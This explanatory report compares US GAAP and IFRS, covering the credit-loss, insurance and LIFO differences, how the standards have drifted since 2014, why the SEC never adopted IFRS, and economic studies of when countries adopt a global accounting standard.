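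In January 2011 the boards published a joint compromise that separated sound loans from troubled ones, which they later refined into three "buckets". A bank would set aside money to cover only part of the expected losses on a loan in the first bucket, and all of the expected losses once the loan's credit quality had clearly worsened. FASB abandoned this plan in August 2012. The IASB built its final standard, IFRS 9, on the three buckets and issued it in July 2014, effective from 2018. FASB issued its own model, current expected credit losses (CECL), in June 2016, with start dates from 2020.

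To see the difference, suppose that a bank makes new loans totaling $1 million. It expects 1% of them to default within a year and 5% to default at some point before they fall due, and it expects to lose 40% of the money on each default. Ignoring discounting, the first allowances are:

- IFRS 9: 1,000,000 × 1% × 40% = $4,000
- CECL: 1,000,000 × 5% × 40% = $20,000

Now suppose the economy weakens, the lifetime default rate rises to 10%, and the loans' credit risk has increased significantly. The bank needs an allowance of $40,000 under both standards, so it has to charge another $36,000 against profit under IFRS 9 and another $20,000 under CECL. CECL recognizes more of the loss at the start, while IFRS 9 can produce a sudden jump in the allowance when loans deteriorate. FASB called this jump a "cliff effect" and gave it as one reason for leaving the joint plan. It also feared that banks would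 manipulate their profits by choosing when to move loans between buckets, and that investors would struggle to interpret an allowance calculated in two ways.

Agreement was harder because American banks already held larger allowances than many foreign ones, partly because they were quicker to assume that losses had occurred but not yet come to light. O'Hanlon and colleagues found that a method that raised allowances abroad might therefore have lowered them in the United States. FASB would have had difficulty defending such a reduction after a crisis in which banks had set aside too little.

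The people who wrote to the boards were divided along similar lines. O'Hanlon and colleagues examined letters about the 2011 compromise from 111 respondents outside the United States and 72 inside it. Among the non-US respondents, 86% at least partly supported separating sound loans from troubled ones, and 76% at least partly supported spreading expected losses over time. Among the US respondents, the figures were 49% and 26%. Some respondents may have been following the position their own standard setter had already taken, so the letters don't show that national opinion caused the split.

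FASB also went against the wishes of many American banks. When it proposed immediate recognition of all expected losses in 2012, 85% of the American respondents in the sample objected. Community banks and credit unions made up more than half of those respondents, but 69% of the others objected too. Investors strongly preferred full recognition, according to Hashim and colleagues. FASB kept the approach but made it easier to apply by letting banks use past loss rates for periods they couldn't reasonably forecast. Its chairman, Russell Golden, argued that recording the full amount at once matched "the economics of lending", the Journal of Accountancy reported. Two FASB members dissented, partly because of the first-day loss.

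Investors were also divided. In a survey of more than 300 members of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 47% preferred the IASB's model and 44% preferred FASB's, with clear regional differences, according to FM magazine's *Survey shows division over FASB, IASB credit loss proposals*.

The IASB had doubts about the 12-month allowance, which it had accepted partly in the hope of reaching agreement with FASB. It recognized that the allowance, too, produced a small loss on the first day. After FASB left, the IASB kept the allowance in IFRS 9 as a workable approximation because it didn't want to delay the standard by starting again.

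### Insurance

The boards also began a joint insurance project, but in 2014 FASB decided to make limited improvements to existing American rules instead, which already gave insurers detailed guidance. The IASB had a stronger reason to write a new standard, because its temporary one from 2004 let insurers continue a wide range of national practices.

In 2017 the IASB issued IFRS 17, which requires insurers to update their estimates of future payouts at each reporting date and to spread their expected profit over the coverage period. FASB issued narrower changes in 2018, mainly for life insurance and other long-term contracts. As with leases, FASB preferred to amend rules that its companies already knew, while the IASB wanted one new model for everyone.

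### LIFO and other differences the projects left in place

Some differences survived because the boards never seriously tried to remove them. The best known concerns inventory, the goods a company holds for sale. When a company buys identical goods at different prices, it must decide which cost to match with each sale. Under "last in, first out", or LIFO, it assumes it sells the most recently bought goods first. US GAAP allows this method, but IFRS bans it.

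Suppose a dealer buys 100 tons of steel at $800 a ton, then another 100 tons at $1,000 a ton, and sells 100 tons for $120,000. Under "first in, first out", or FIFO, which both rulebooks allow, the cost of the sale is $80,000 and the profit is $40,000. Under LIFO, the cost is $100,000 and the profit is $20,000. The remaining steel appears on the balance sheet at $100,000 under FIFO and $80,000 under LIFO.

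When prices rise, LIFO therefore gives a lower profit and a lower tax bill than FIFO. At the 21% federal rate, the dealer owes $4,200 under LIFO and $8,400 under FIFO. LIFO only postpones the difference, which comes due if the dealer later sells the older, cheaper steel without replacing it. But a company that keeps its inventory at the same level can put off the payment for decades.

Under section 472 of the US Internal Revenue Code, a company that uses LIFO on its tax return must also use it when it reports profit to shareholders and lenders. An American company that switched to IFRS would have to give up LIFO in its accounts and would therefore lose it for tax, which made LIFO an obstacle to adopting IFRS. The accounting boards could not remove this obstacle on their own because the requirement is in tax law.

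The rules also still differ on investment property and on research and development, two of the subjects FASB put off in 2008. If a carmaker spends $200 million developing a new engine after showing that the project is feasible and meets the other conditions, it records the spending as an asset under IFRS. Under US GAAP, it generally deducts the full amount from profit as the money is spent, although software has its own rules. Companies using IFRS must also reverse a write-down of a factory if its value recovers, which US GAAP forbids for assets a company continues to use.

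### How the rules have drifted since 2014

Since the joint projects ended, each board has set its own priorities. IASB chair Andreas Barckow has described keeping converged standards converged as "easier said than done" (quoted in CFA Institute, 2024).

The IASB had moved to the American approach to segment reporting, but FASB has since required companies to disclose more about the expenses of each line of business, starting with their annual reports for 2024. The CFA Institute expected American companies' disclosures to become longer and more detailed than those of companies using IFRS, noting that the IASB had no similar project.

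In 2021, FASB also changed how a buyer accounts for a takeover target's contracts with customers. Suppose a software company has collected $10 million for subscriptions it hasn't yet delivered, and another company buys it. A buyer using US GAAP now generally records the full $10 million as an obligation and reports it as revenue when it delivers the service. A buyer using IFRS must record the obligation at fair value. If that is $6 million, the buyer later reports $4 million less revenue from the same customers. Both buyers apply almost the same revenue standard. The difference comes from the takeover rules, which the boards had also largely converged.

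A larger change comes in 2027, when companies start applying IFRS 18, the IASB's new standard on presenting financial statements. They will have to sort most income and expenses into operating, investing and financing categories and show an operating profit that every company calculates the same way. If managers publicize a figure of their own, such as "adjusted operating profit", they may have to explain it in the notes, where auditors will check it. American public companies are not allowed to put such figures in their financial statements, according to EY.

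FASB has instead chosen to give investors more detail in the notes, leaving the income statement unchanged. From 2027, American public companies will have to break down certain expenses there, showing items such as pay and depreciation. Boissou and Kumah (2026), in *Q2 2026 new IFRS® Accounting Standards and amendments*, called these disclosures "similar in spirit" to some of those in IFRS 18, though possibly more cumbersome. The two boards responded to a similar demand within a few months of each other but didn't write a common rule.

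The IASB and FASB are also working separately on intangible assets, such as software and patents. In 2024 the IASB began research for a comprehensive review of its intangibles standard, while FASB has dealt with individual topics. FASB issued new rules for crypto assets and for software that companies develop for their own use, and it has proposed rules for environmental credits. American companies now carry most crypto assets at market value and include the gains and losses in profit. IFRS has no dedicated crypto standard, so companies usually apply its general rules on intangibles or inventory. KPMG's *IFRS® compared to US GAAP* (2025) told companies that report under both systems to expect further differences.

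But the boards have sometimes moved closer together. In 2026 the IASB issued IFRS 20 for businesses whose prices a regulator controls, such as electricity networks. If a storm causes $50 million of damage and the regulator lets the network recover the cost through next year's bills, the network can record its right to the money as an asset this year. US GAAP already took a similar approach, and Boissou and Kumah described the two standards as "conceptually aligned", although their detailed requirements differ. In 2025 FASB narrowed its definition of a derivative, bringing it closer to an exclusion in IFRS 9.

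### Did convergence peak in the late 2010s?

The CFA Institute argues that convergence peaked in the late 2010s, which reasonably describes the rules companies were using. The common revenue standard took effect for most listed companies in 2018 and the two lease standards in 2019, while many of the separate standards took effect later.

The boards' willingness to agree peaked before the late 2010s. They issued their last major common standard, on revenue, in May 2014, two years after they split on credit losses and two months after they split on leases. Compliance Week wrote at the time that it might be the last major converged standard for a while. The late 2010s look like the high point because companies needed several years to start using the standards the boards had already agreed on. Even then, banks' financial statements were becoming less alike, since IFRS 9 took effect in 2018 while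 American banks were still using the old incurred-loss approach.

The date also depends on how similar two standards must be to count as converged. The CFA Institute includes leases among the converged standards, yet it wrote in its paper on the lease rules that the difference between US GAAP and IFRS was where the new standard "gets messy for investors". As evidence of later divergence, the institute cites selected new standards and projects, but it doesn't measure the overall difference between the two rulebooks. It has also campaigned for decades for a single set of standards, so it has reason to draw attention to new gaps.

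EY is more reassuring, finding more similarities than differences for most common transactions even in 2026. But its guide generally leaves out differences that affect only disclosure, and it doesn't yet cover IFRS 18, so it misses much of the recent drift. The two assessments are compatible, because a company will usually report similar figures for an ordinary sale or takeover under either system, while the accompanying explanations and subtotals are becoming less alike. Large differences in profit remain more likely at banks, insurers and companies that use LIFO or spend heavily on development.

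## Why did the SEC not adopt IFRS?

The SEC never voted to reject IFRS. Its commissioners received a staff report in July 2012 and left the matter open. Since no official decision explains why the United States stayed out, the reasons have to be inferred from the staff's findings, later speeches and the events of the time.

SEC staff published their report on chief accountant James Kroeker's last day in office, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012). The 127-page report made no recommendation. The staff acknowledged that the financial reporting community worldwide considered IFRS high-quality. But they left open whether adoption would serve American investors, a "threshold policy question" that they said needed more analysis, Compliance Week reported.

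The IFRS Foundation's trustees regretted that the SEC staff's report lacked an action plan, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation Trustees respond to SEC staff IFRS report* (2012). In October, the foundation's staff replied to the report at length. They were arguing for adoption, but they could draw on the experience of more than 100 countries that had already switched.

### Control over American rules

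SEC staff learned early in their work that most people in the American markets opposed making the IASB's standards directly binding, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Releases Staff Report on IFRS Work Plan*. The IASB had no specific mandate to consider the needs of any one market. The staff therefore thought the United States would still need a body like FASB to approve each standard, an idea carried over from condorsement.

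The IFRS Foundation's staff accepted this kind of review, which typically took the EU eight to ten months for each standard. They asked only that the United States rarely make exceptions, because other countries might treat American changes as permission to make their own. The objection therefore ruled out only one form of adoption.

The two staffs disagreed more seriously about the transition. Many American companies wanted FASB to bring IFRS into US GAAP gradually, but the Foundation's staff could find no jurisdiction that had succeeded by moving one standard at a time. Britain had tried for several years before concluding that it could not finish that way. International standards refer to one another, so a company partway through the change might have accounts that were hard to compare with those prepared under either system. Britain's attempt alone is weak evidence that a longer American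 program would have failed, but the SEC had no successful example to follow.

### Gaps in the standards and uneven application

US GAAP had specific rules for oil and gas producers, investment companies, broker-dealers and businesses with regulated prices. IFRS had none for these industries and offered little on insurance. SEC staff wanted to keep the American guidance until the IASB had studied each industry and filled any gaps. They admitted US GAAP had gaps too, though Americans thought the gaps in IFRS were larger.

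The IFRS Foundation's staff answered that the IASB preferred to write rules for activities, so that a retailer and a property company that both own rental buildings would account for them in the same way. They also pointed out that an SEC advisory committee had recommended in 2008 that US GAAP drop most of its industry guidance. Where IFRS had no detailed rules, a country could often keep its own. Australia kept its insurance standard, and Australian insurers could still state that they complied with IFRS. This doesn't work when the domestic rule contradicts an international one. Canada had that problem with investment companies and had to exempt them from IFRS temporarily.

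SEC staff also found that companies generally complied with IFRS but didn't always apply them in the same way. In 2011, companies holding identical Greek government bonds wrote them down by between zero and 50%. The staff wanted the committee that interprets IFRS to respond faster to such problems.

The Foundation's staff accepted that the committee had been too slow and said it was already working under new criteria. They also said that national regulators were responsible for enforcement, so the SEC would still enforce the standards for American companies after a switch. This answered the worry about enforcement at home, but American investors would still depend on foreign regulators to enforce the standards for foreign companies, which limited how much comparability the United States could gain by adopting IFRS.

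### Who would pay for the IASB

The Journal of Accountancy suggested that funding might be the biggest obstacle to adoption. SEC staff expected seven large accounting firms to provide about a quarter of the IFRS Foundation's 2012 funding. The staff worried that this made the IASB look dependent on firms with a direct interest in its rules. They also counted fewer than 30 contributing countries and noted that the Foundation could not compel anyone to pay.

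The IFRS Foundation's staff generously counted 69 countries as supporters, listing EU members separately and including countries that paid only royalties. Their better evidence was that voluntary funding had fallen from 43% of income in 2007 to 33% in 2011.

They also pointed out that the United States was paying much less than its share. Based on the size of its economy, it should have contributed £4,256,043 in 2012, or 20% of the total, but the Foundation expected to collect £1.3 million. Americans held 20–25% of the seats on the Foundation's bodies but provided less than 10% of the money from individual countries. SEC staff were therefore criticizing the Foundation's reliance on private money while the lack of American public funding increased that reliance.

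The missing £3 million a year was small compared with what even one large company might spend on switching to IFRS, but it was difficult to find a lawful and dependable way to pay it. The SEC could not raise money for a private organization and might have needed Congress to approve a direct payment. The SEC's chairman raised the funding problem again in 2025, after the debate over adoption had ended.

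### Laws, contracts and taxes

Many American laws, regulations and contracts refer to US GAAP. If the SEC had simply told companies to use IFRS instead, Congress and state legislatures might have had to change some of those laws. Banking regulators and others that rely on companies' accounts also feared having less influence over a global board than over FASB.

Other countries had found a way around the legal problem. The IFRS Foundation's staff explained that Australia kept the term "Australian Accounting Standards" in its laws and used IFRS as the content of those standards. Condorsement would have done much the same with US GAAP, but it would have preserved only the wording of contracts. If a loan agreement limits a company's debt to three times its earnings under US GAAP, a change in how the company calculates earnings could put it in breach.

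Taxes were harder to deal with because of LIFO (last-in, first-out) inventory accounting. The LIFO Coalition, a lobby group, estimated that adopting IFRS without breaking the link between tax returns and company accounts would cost the affected companies $60–70 billion. The IFRS Foundation's staff replied that the coalition itself saw LIFO as a tax matter and believed the US Treasury could let companies keep using it.

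Brazil had handled a similar conflict by separating its tax rules from company accounts, and Korea had done so by changing parts of its tax law to match IFRS. A government can therefore solve the problem if it wants to. But the SEC could not do so by itself, and it had no reason to assume that Congress or the Treasury would act.

### How much would the switch have cost?

Companies told SEC staff that full adoption could be among the most expensive accounting changes they had ever made, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Many doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. Most gave no figure, but one large multinational estimated that it would spend over $400 million applying four of the joint FASB–IASB projects to past as well as future years. The IFRS Foundation's staff objected that such costs should not be counted, because American companies would have to apply the new joint standards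 even if they stayed with US GAAP.

The SEC had itself estimated in its 2008 roadmap that about 110 large companies would qualify for early use of IFRS and would spend about $32 million each, or $3.5 billion in total. The Journal of Accountancy described this as the cost of the first three years of filings, but the publication CFO said the $32 million was for the annual reports that companies would file in 2010, and that the SEC expected costs to fall by as much as 75% the following year.

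The Foundation's staff collected much lower figures from abroad.

| Place | Companies | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| United States (SEC estimate, 2008) | About 110 very large companies | About $32 million each |
| Canada (survey, 2010) | 146 respondents | 68% budgeted C$500,000 or less; 5% budgeted more than C$5 million |
| Korea | Non-financial companies | $250,000 |
| Korea | Financial companies | $2.4 million |
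| Brazil (survey, 2011) | Public companies | Less than $1 million for 77% |

The American estimate was modest relative to revenue, and it looks much larger than the others mainly because it covered some of the world's largest companies. According to Accountancy Age's *US pushes button on $3.5bn convergence* (2008), the SEC expected these companies to spend 0.125–0.13% of revenue in the first year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $25–26 million. European companies with less than €500 million in revenue spent about 0.31% of revenue on the switch and another 0.06% each year on applying the standards. For a company with €200 million in revenue, that is about €620,000 at first and €120,000 a year afterwards.

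These figures suggest that small companies had more reason to worry than large ones. They would probably have spent a larger share of their revenue on the change, and many had no foreign investors or subsidiaries to make it worthwhile. About 10,000 companies filed reports with the SEC, so a study of the 110 largest was weak evidence about the typical one.

The IFRS Foundation's staff complained that the SEC report contained no analysis of the benefits of adopting IFRS. They included a research review by Ann Tarca, an accounting professor and former academic fellow at the IASB. Several studies found that after a country adopted IFRS, its companies raised capital more cheaply, foreign investors bought more of their shares, and analysts made better forecasts. The gains tended to be larger where regulators enforced the rules well and where the old national rules had differed greatly from IFRS.

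The United States had strong enforcement, but after ten years of convergence its standards were already fairly close to IFRS, and they were well known abroad. The Foundation's staff conceded that the immediate benefits of adopting IFRS would be smaller than in countries whose old standards only local investors understood. Convergence had made the switch cheaper for American companies but had also reduced its benefits.

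Some of the other obstacles in the SEC report persisted partly because the SEC had not decided whether to adopt IFRS. Smaller investors were unwilling to learn the standards until they knew whether American companies would use them, and employees at most companies knew little about them. In Canada, accountants began most of their training after the authorities had set a date for the switch.

### Political pressure during the financial crisis

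The financial crisis gave Americans a reason to doubt the IASB's independence from political pressure, but Congress soon put similar pressure on FASB. In 2008, banks in the US and Europe reported large losses because the market value of their securities had collapsed. US GAAP let a bank move securities out of its trading category in rare circumstances, so that further falls in price would not automatically reduce its profit. The international standard on financial instruments, IAS 39, generally did not.

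On October 7, 2008, EU finance ministers called for European companies to have the same reporting rules as their competitors, according to a European Commission statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008). The IASB amended IAS 39 within a week. With the trustees' agreement, it skipped its usual public consultation, according to IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*. The board feared that the EU would otherwise carve out more of the standard, according to The Accountant. IASB chairman David Tweedie said the board would not have made the amendment without the crisis.

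Banks could apply the change from July 1. Suppose a bank held bonds worth €95 million on that date and €80 million at the end of September. Under the old rule, it had to report a €15 million loss for the quarter. The change let it avoid the loss by moving the bonds to another category at their July value, as long as it still expected to receive all the payments due.

By the end of October, the European Commission had asked the IASB to deal with three further matters in time for year-end accounts, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008).

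On March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to produce new guidance on market-value accounting within three weeks or face legislation (Insurance Journal, *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting*, 2009). Herz at first agreed to the deadline, then said he had to consult his colleagues. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, said in a statement that emergencies required "expeditious action, not academic treatises" (House Financial Services Committee, 2009). He guaranteed that one of three pending bills would become law by early April if the regulators and standard setters did nothing (Khaleej Times, *US lawmakers seek mark-to-mkt guidance in 3 weeks*).

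FASB changed its rules on market values and on losses on financial assets in April. The Accountant reported that European finance ministers then summoned Tweedie to explain how the IASB would respond to the "potential competitive distortions" this had caused. A few months earlier, in 2008, European politicians had also used a different American rule to demand a change from the IASB.

FASB and the IASB both gave way quickly to political pressure, so these events don't show that FASB was more independent. But Congress could threaten to overrule FASB, whereas it would have to compete with the EU and others for influence over the IASB if American companies used IFRS. This may have made adoption less attractive in Washington, although SEC staff did not make that argument in their 2012 report. They noted the risk of political influence on the IASB but accepted that other standard setters faced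 it too.

The crisis also left the SEC with less time for accounting standards. In 2010, a few months after the SEC confirmed its plan to decide in 2011, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform that required the agency to write many new rules. The JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for smaller companies to raise money, added to the work. In December 2013, Paul Beswick, who succeeded Kroeker as chief accountant, attributed the delay to this workload, according to FM magazine's *Beswick* (2013). He said the five commissioners could handle only so much at once, but insisted that they still considered IFRS very important and hoped to decide soon.

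### From adoption to an optional supplement

The next chief accountant, James Schnurr, proposed a much smaller step in December 2014. He suggested letting American companies publish IFRS figures as a supplement to their US GAAP accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and International Accounting Standards*. An American carmaker could then have given investors figures that were easier to compare with a German rival's, while keeping its official accounts in US GAAP.

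The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had wanted to go further and let American companies file IFRS accounts instead of US GAAP ones, as foreign companies already could. But in June 2014 members of a congressional caucus on accounting had revived the old objection to a "two-GAAP environment". Schnurr's idea largely avoided that objection, because every American company would still have had to report under US GAAP. Companies would have had to pay for a second set of figures, though, so the idea was likely to appeal mainly to those with foreign competitors or investors.

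The SEC's leaders disagreed on what to do. At a House hearing in March 2015, chair Mary Jo White supported a single set of high-quality global standards. The next day, Commissioner Kara Stein called this a "wonderful vision" with many shortcomings, and said she saw no convincing need to abandon US GAAP. She thought regulators should move on from the contest between the two systems and focus on what investors needed in a digital economy.

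In December 2016, chief accountant Wesley Bricker said that US GAAP and FASB's independent process would continue to best serve investors in American companies for at least the foreseeable future. In January 2017, shortly before leaving office, White urged continued American support for globally accepted standards. The SEC never turned Schnurr's proposal into a rule.

### Stated reasons and likely motives

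SEC officials attributed their inaction to the unresolved problems in the staff report and the agency's heavy workload. The workload plausibly explains the delay up to 2013, since Dodd-Frank became law after the SEC had set its timetable. It doesn't explain why the agency later stopped pursuing even an optional supplement.

Others thought the reason was political. Sean Lager, an accountant who led his firm's IFRS group, told the Journal of Accountancy in October 2012 that the presidential election had overshadowed the subject. The election could explain a few months of delay, but the SEC still didn't act afterward.

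More likely, the commissioners had little to gain from a decision. Requiring IFRS would have drawn objections from small companies, LIFO users and some members of Congress. Waiting caused fewer immediate problems, because foreign companies could already use IFRS in New York and American ones could keep the system they knew. It also left US GAAP in place without any commissioner having to argue that it was better. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2015 that Congress seemed unlikely to step in unless the SEC changed the status quo.

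## Why can some large economies stay outside a global standard?

A country gains from switching to a global standard if:

added network benefit + gain in quality or fit > switching cost

The network benefit of a global standard is only what a country would gain beyond the network it already has. American companies already share rules with thousands of others in the US, so adopting IFRS would mainly make their accounts easier to compare with foreign ones. The gain in quality or fit can be negative if the new rules suit a country's courts, taxes or investors less well than the old ones.

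A large home market can reverse the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that common rules save 0.1% of the value of trade and investment with IFRS countries each year. Switching to them costs 0.3% of one year's national output, and the new rules are as good as the old.

| Invented figures | Small economy | Large economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Yearly dealings with IFRS countries | $60 billion | $1 trillion |
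| Savings over ten years | $600 million | $10 billion |
| Switching cost | $300 million | $30 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $300 million | Loss of $20 billion |

The large economy would save more in total, but for every dollar saved it would have to retrain more accountants and change more contracts. With these numbers, a country breaks even within ten years if its dealings with IFRS countries are worth 30% of its output. The large economy gets closer to 30% each time another country adopts IFRS. But if all its foreign dealings total only 25% of its output, it does better outside even after every other country has joined.

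Whether switching is worthwhile also depends on how much a country values future savings. If the large economy saves $1 billion a year forever, those savings are worth $20 billion today at a discount rate of 5%, which is less than the $30 billion cost of switching. At 3%, they are worth about $33 billion, which is more than the cost.

### Did network benefits persuade countries to adopt IFRS?

In 2006 the head of Ghana's accountancy body said that the country "had no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon". Ramanna and Sletten (2013), in *Network Effects in Countries’ Adoption of IFRS*, tested whether other countries felt the same pull. They classified 92 jurisdictions in each year from 2003 to 2008 on three levels:

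1. no IFRS activity;
2. partial adoption, meaning a convergence project, optional use, or a requirement for some listed companies;
3. full adoption, meaning a requirement for all listed companies.

Over the six years, the number of jurisdictions on the first level fell from 61 to 30, and the number on the third rose from 18 to 32.

Ramanna and Sletten measured the network benefit by each country's trade with full adopters as a share of its output. For example, a country that produces $50 billion a year and does $5 billion of trade with countries that require IFRS would score 10%. If another partner, with which it trades $10 billion, then adopts IFRS, the score rises to 30%, although the country's trade hasn't changed. Trade is relevant because suppliers often sell on credit and use their customers' accounts to judge whether those customers will pay.

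Governments typically decided about two years before the new rules took effect, and trade might already have changed by the time they did. The researchers therefore used trade figures from three years earlier, either directly in one version of the measure or to predict current trade in the other.

Their first regressions included country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove the influence of lasting features such as legal tradition. They then added year fixed effects to remove worldwide trends, and controls for rival explanations such as pressure from the World Bank, internet use, the presence of large audit firms and the strength of the rule of law.

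The table shows how far countries moved from the first level towards the second when their network benefit rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Regression | Smallest quarter of economies | Average size | Largest quarter of economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country effects, predicted trade | 46% | 25% | 5% |
| Country effects, past trade | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Year effects and controls added, predicted trade | 36% | 15% | −7% |
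| Year effects and controls added, past trade | 17% | 7% | −3% |

These percentages measure distance along a scale, not the chance of adopting IFRS. In the first row, the smallest economies moved almost half a step and the largest barely moved. The negative figures suggest that network benefits had little or no effect on large economies, and probably don't mean that the benefits drove them away.

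The pattern fits the model, but the study offers only limited evidence about the United States. Ramanna and Sletten measured only trade, because few countries had suitable data on investment. Americans held trillions of dollars of foreign shares, so a trade measure leaves out much of what they might have gained. The largest quarter also contains about 22 economies, many far smaller than the United States. The dataset records no significant American activity through 2008, although FASB and the IASB had been working on convergence since 2002.

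The European Union also accounts for much of the result. Ramanna and Sletten counted the EU and its closest partners as one jurisdiction because they adopted IFRS jointly in 2005. Among countries with no IFRS activity, past trade with full adopters averaged less than 2% of output in the 2005 data and about 26% in the 2006 data, when the EU was first counted as an adopter. Without trade with Europe, the effect was weaker on one measure and statistically insignificant on the other. Many countries may therefore have been following one very large market rather than responding to a steadily growing number of adopters.

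Other statistical methods gave less consistent support. In a model of how soon countries adopted IFRS, the expected effects appeared with predicted trade but not with past trade. In another model, which treated the three levels as unordered categories, there was no evidence that size mattered. Neither model could include country fixed effects, so both were worse at separating network benefits from lasting national differences.

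The same researchers had earlier reached partly different conclusions. *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?* (Ramanna and Sletten, 2009) studied 102 countries outside the EU and found no evidence that a country's overall trade and investment affected its decision. It found that countries were more likely to adopt IFRS if others in their region had done so. In the later study, trade with adopters affected the decision, but neighbors' choices did not. The findings on trade are compatible, because a country can trade heavily without trading much with IFRS users, but the findings on neighbors are harder to reconcile.

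In the earlier study, countries became more likely to adopt IFRS as the quality of their government institutions rose, up to a point, and then less likely. Ramanna and Sletten reasoned that a government must be capable of making the change, but that countries with the best institutions would lose more by giving up their own rules.

### How much would the United States have gained?

While the SEC was considering its 2008 roadmap, FASB and its parent body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, commissioned an analysis from three accounting professors, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki. The foundation sent their report to the SEC (Financial Accounting Foundation, 2009). The professors expected IFRS to make little difference to the quality of American accounts, because US GAAP was already good and companies' reporting also depends on enforcement, lawsuits and pressure from investors,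 which adopting IFRS would not change.

Adopting IFRS was expected to make American accounts only modestly easier to compare with foreign ones. American companies already had many domestic peers using the same rules, and IFRS and US GAAP were fairly close. Companies also tend to apply IFRS the way they applied their old national rules, so German and French companies, for example, can both follow IFRS and still make different choices where the standards leave room for judgment.

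The United States had also received part of the benefit of a global standard while keeping its own rules. When dozens of countries replaced their rules with IFRS, an American fund manager who invested in all of them had to learn one foreign rulebook instead of dozens. Switching American companies to IFRS would have been a smaller simplification, reducing the manager's rulebooks from two to one.

To estimate the cost, the professors applied European survey figures to 6,822 American companies. This gave an average of $420,000 for each of the 5,006 smaller companies and $3.24 million for each of the 1,816 larger ones, or about $8 billion in total. They called this conservative because it excluded financial institutions and companies that traded only outside the main exchanges. The total was still less than 0.1% of one year's sales for the companies included. The United States is rich enough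 to afford that, but the expected benefit was also small.

Hail, Leuz and Wysocki (2011) later summarized the trade-off. Investors would get modest benefits every year, multinationals would get most of the future cost savings, and all companies would pay for the transition. The country could therefore gain overall even if most of its companies lost. They did not say whether the total would be positive or negative, because that depended on the time horizon and the discount rate, as in the invented example.

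There was some disagreement about how well IFRS suited the United States. FASB's letter cited the argument that the international standard on uncertain liabilities clashed with American litigation. If a drug company privately expects to lose $50 million in a lawsuit and has to publish information that points to this figure, the other side learns how much to demand in a settlement. The professors saw no major incompatibilities and thought the United States could adapt, but they expected American lawsuits to create demand for more detailed rules. IFRS in the United States might then have diverged from IFRS elsewhere.

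They also worried about giving the IASB a monopoly, since a standard setter without rivals has less reason to innovate or respond to criticism. Bushman and Landsman (2010) discussed the work of researchers who went further, favoring competition between standard setters and doubting that a single global one could succeed in the long run. But Hail and his colleagues thought the argument was much weaker when each standard setter had a region to itself, because most companies could not choose between standards. US GAAP and IFRS competed mainly for governments' support.

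Staying out also carried risks. In *Global Accounting Convergence and the Potential Adoption of IFRS by the U.S.*, a 2009 talk on the report, Leuz warned that the United States could lose its "seat at the table". He still guessed that it was unlikely to adopt IFRS in the near term. He expected the two boards to keep bringing their standards closer together instead, and they did so for several years.

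### Had the United States already got what it wanted?

In *The Political Economy of International Standard Setting in Financial Reporting* (2017), the legal scholar Zehra Kavame Eroglu argues that IFRS are Anglo-American standards, and that the United States supported them to replace the world's patchwork of rules with a system similar to US GAAP. On this view, the project could succeed without the United States adopting IFRS itself.

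American officials supported the project from early on. The SEC backed American accountants' involvement in founding the IASB's predecessor in 1973 and encouraged its work on core standards in a 1997 report to Congress, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Analysis of SEC Final Staff Report*. In May 2000, an international association of securities regulators, whose leading member was the SEC, endorsed the international standards. *Whose Trojan Horse?* (Gelter and Kavame Eroglu, 2014) therefore rejects the idea that Europeans invented IFRS to colonize American accounting. Many continental Europeans saw IFRS as a foreign import.

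It is harder to show that the United States intended to stay out from the beginning. FASB told the SEC in 2007 that investors would be better off if American companies moved to an improved version of IFRS, and the SEC then spent years studying how to do it. These steps suggest that not everyone saw the standards as meant only for other countries.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Whatever their intentions, American officials had helped to make foreign accounts more like American ones, which reduced what the United States could gain by switching to IFRS. This version also fits the professors' analysis. In Oxford Law Blogs (2022), Kavame Eroglu described the United States as the only developed country that had not adopted IFRS, although Japan has only made the standards optional.

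### Auditors, lawsuits and commissioners

Large audit firms had less to gain from IFRS in the United States than in continental Europe, according to Gelter, because US GAAP was already complex and designed for investors. In continental Europe, IFRS gave them a chance to win clients from local firms that knew only the national rules. Gelter cites research showing that European companies were significantly more likely to move to an international audit firm in the year IFRS became compulsory, and studies from several countries that linked IFRS with higher audit fees.

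Gelter also thinks that auditors in the United States stood to lose a legal defense under IFRS. American investors sue far more often than British ones, and a detailed rulebook lets an auditor defend a decision by pointing to a specific rule. IFRS can require a company to depart from a rule if following it would give a misleading picture, so an auditor who had approved accounts that followed every rule might still have to argue that the overall picture was fair.

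This protection may be weaker than auditors believe. A federal appeals court held in 1969 that following accepted accounting principles did not guarantee safety from prosecution, though Gelter notes the position later fell into disuse. Investors also struggle to win cases against auditors, whichever rules apply, because in many fraud suits they must prove more than a mistake.

A bigger problem with this explanation is that large audit firms publicly supported global standards and stood to earn fees from an American switch, so they can hardly have been the main opponents. Gelter acknowledges that the evidence doesn't clearly show their lobbying affected which countries adopted IFRS. The theory better explains why accountants in general didn't push harder to replace rules they already knew well.

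*Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, 2025) traces SEC commissioners' disagreement over IFRS to their ideology, using the party that nominated them as a guide. The study draws on public material and interviews with one SEC chair, four commissioners and nine senior staff members. *How Political Ideology Stalled SEC's IFRS Adoption* (2025), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that political divisions, rather than purely technical concerns, may have decided the matter.

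Ideology could explain why the SEC's commissioners found it hard to agree on adopting IFRS, but not why they could leave the question open for so long. Chairs selected by the same president led the agency from 2009 to 2017, and it still made no decision. A small country that depended on foreign capital would have been hurt more by such a delay.

### Does power explain the pattern better?

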